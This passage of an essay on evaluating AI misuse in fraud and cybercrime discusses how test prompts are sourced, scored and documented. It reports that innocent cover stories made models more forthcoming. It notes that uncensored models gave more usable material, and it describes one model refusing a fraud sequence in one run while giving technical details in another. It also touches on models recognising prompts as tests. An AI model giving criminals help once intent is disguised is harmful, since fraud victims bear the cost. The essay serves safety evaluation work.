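They wrote each sequence in two versions, one that stated the criminal purpose and one that gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a security presentation. This made 216 prompts. They ran the sequences on 14 models with different settings, for a total of 20,088 evaluations, each repeated five times. GPT-4.1 gave every answer two grades from 1 to 6, one for how ready the material was to use and one for how far the information went beyond a basic web search.

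| | Ready to use | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 1 or 2 (refusal or generic) | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Answers scoring 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| The same, for uncensored models | 22.5% | 10.7% |
| Average gain from innocent wording | 0.86 points | 1.20 points |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited help with these crimes. Innocent wording made more difference for identity theft than for the other two crimes. The average score for ready-to-use material rose from 1.17, almost complete refusal, to 1.89. Standard jailbreaks added to the model's instructions made no clear difference.

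The two versions ask for the same information. Logged prompts don't allow this comparison, because people who state a criminal purpose openly probably want different things from people who hide it. A difference in the answers they get could therefore come from what they ask for. The result also undermines reweighting by category, since models handle the two versions differently even though both count as identity theft.

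The 88.5% is an average over a mix of prompt sequences and model settings that the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often a scammer would fail to get useful help. Half of the sequences state the criminal purpose, and more than half of the model settings are versions of Claude. The figure also counts each answer separately, while a scammer may need only one useful answer. If each answer independently had a 5.6% chance of being ready to use, about half of the 12-prompt sequences would contain at least one. Real successes probably cluster in certain models and stages, so the true share of such sequences is likely lower.

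The AI Security Institute's own summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, is also hard to reconcile with the paper. According to the summary, the most useful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. But the paper classifies only two of its 14 models as uncensored, and those two produced about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers if every setting received the same number of prompts. The summary may also be counting ordinary open-weight models as weakened.

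The study covers text only, so it doesn't measure cloned voices or fake photographs. Experts judged from experience what a web search would find, so the study has no real comparison with one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what scammers can get from current ones, though the method will stay useful for longer.

### What experts can get wrong

Whoever writes a test prompt knows the intent behind it, which is a big advantage over logged prompts. But experts can misjudge how offenders behave. Police know most about the frauds that were reported and investigated, so their knowledge also leaves out much of the dark figure of unrecorded offences.

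Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known written test sets, overuse openly incriminating wording. Lukošiūtė and Swanda make a similar complaint about cybersecurity tests, some of which include outright questions about how to make money with ransomware. They wrote 100 technical questions that were more realistic, but none covers getting into a network or moving from one machine to another inside it. A written set can therefore have gaps, as a log can, even when its wording is realistic.

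Experts may also test for the wrong skill. Cormac Herley, the Microsoft researcher who criticised cybercrime surveys, argues that scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply (cited by Lukošiūtė and Swanda). If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's phishing emails are could fail to measure the skill some scammers want.

Reviewers can catch some unrealistic prompts. Language models wrote the prompts for CAREBench, and a clinical psychologist checked those in which a child confides in a chatbot about mental health. The psychologist rated 73% of these as very realistic and 88% as very plausible, and the researchers revised the ones the psychologist flagged. A child-safety practitioner checked the prompts about grooming and exploitation. This kind of review can show that someone might plausibly type a prompt, but not how many people do.

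### Putting the two kinds together

Logged and written prompts have different gaps, so a test set can use both. Suppose a model fails on 2% of logged misuse prompts and on 20% of expert-written prompts for concealed misuse. If between 30% and 60% of misuse is concealed, the overall failure rate is between 7.4% and 12.8%. Without the expert-written prompts, the failure rate on concealed misuse could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 60.8%.

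Most of that precision comes from assuming that real concealed misuse succeeds as often as the experts' version. If its success rate could be from 10% to 30%, the range widens to 4.4% to 18.8%. The wider range is still useful, and evaluators should publish it with the assumptions behind it.

Evaluators can also combine logged and expert-written text in a single prompt. An expert could rewrite a blunt logged request to hide its purpose, then run both versions. Or the expert could continue a harmless logged conversation in the same style until it becomes a fraud. Models might be less likely to identify these prompts as tests, since the models in OpenAI's study rarely misclassified real conversations as evaluations.

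Test prompts that conceal misuse need to contain some clue that a careful model could detect. A single request for a polite letter about a bond has none, and a model that refused it would also refuse honest firms. A fair test would let the evidence build up over several messages and include an honest customer who makes similar requests. In the fraud study, one model did not act on such clues reliably. It refused a request in one run after reasoning that the sequence "strongly indicates malicious intent", but gave technical details in another run with the same prompt.

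Results for the most serious prompts should be reported separately. In a set of 1,000 prompts, one dangerous answer about a pathogen changes the average by a tenth of a percentage point, which few readers would notice. But a developer might reasonably delay a release because of even one such answer.

### What the documentation should state

Readers can judge what a score means only if they know where the prompts came from. Yu and colleagues found that just 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed specify which risks they leave out. An adequate description needn't be long. Here is one for an imaginary test set:

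| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Opening messages to a free public chatbot, March to May 2026, whose users had agreed to publication |
| Filter | One moderation tool, with its version and threshold. Staff read 2,000 rejected messages and found four cases of misuse |
| Labels | Two reviewers, who counted a prompt as misuse only if the text showed intent to harm others |
| Missing groups | Business accounts, API traffic, private machines, and nearly all languages except English |
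| Missing misuse | Fraud with no sign of its purpose, and anything that takes several messages |
| Written prompts | 200 on concealed fraud by two former investigators, scored separately |
| Suitable uses | Comparing models within a category and finding failures, but not estimating how common misuse is |

The number of cases the filter missed is probably the most useful entry and the easiest to leave out. Lin and colleagues reported it for ToxicChat.

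OpenAI covers some of these points in its descriptions of its difficult production prompts. It says that the conversations are in several languages and run over many turns, and that it deliberately made the set harder than its standard one. It later added that models were already scoring close to the maximum on the standard set, and repeated its warning that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

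No settled standard exists yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on draft guidance until March 31, 2026, and said consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

Researchers can document a test set without publishing its prompts. Mai and colleagues share their prompts and detailed grading rules only with verified researchers, because a tested sequence of requests for fraud could help a fraudster. Keeping prompts private also makes it harder for developers to train on them. But outsiders then can't check the wording, so they depend even more on an accurate account of who wrote the prompts, what evidence the authors used, and which crimes they left out.
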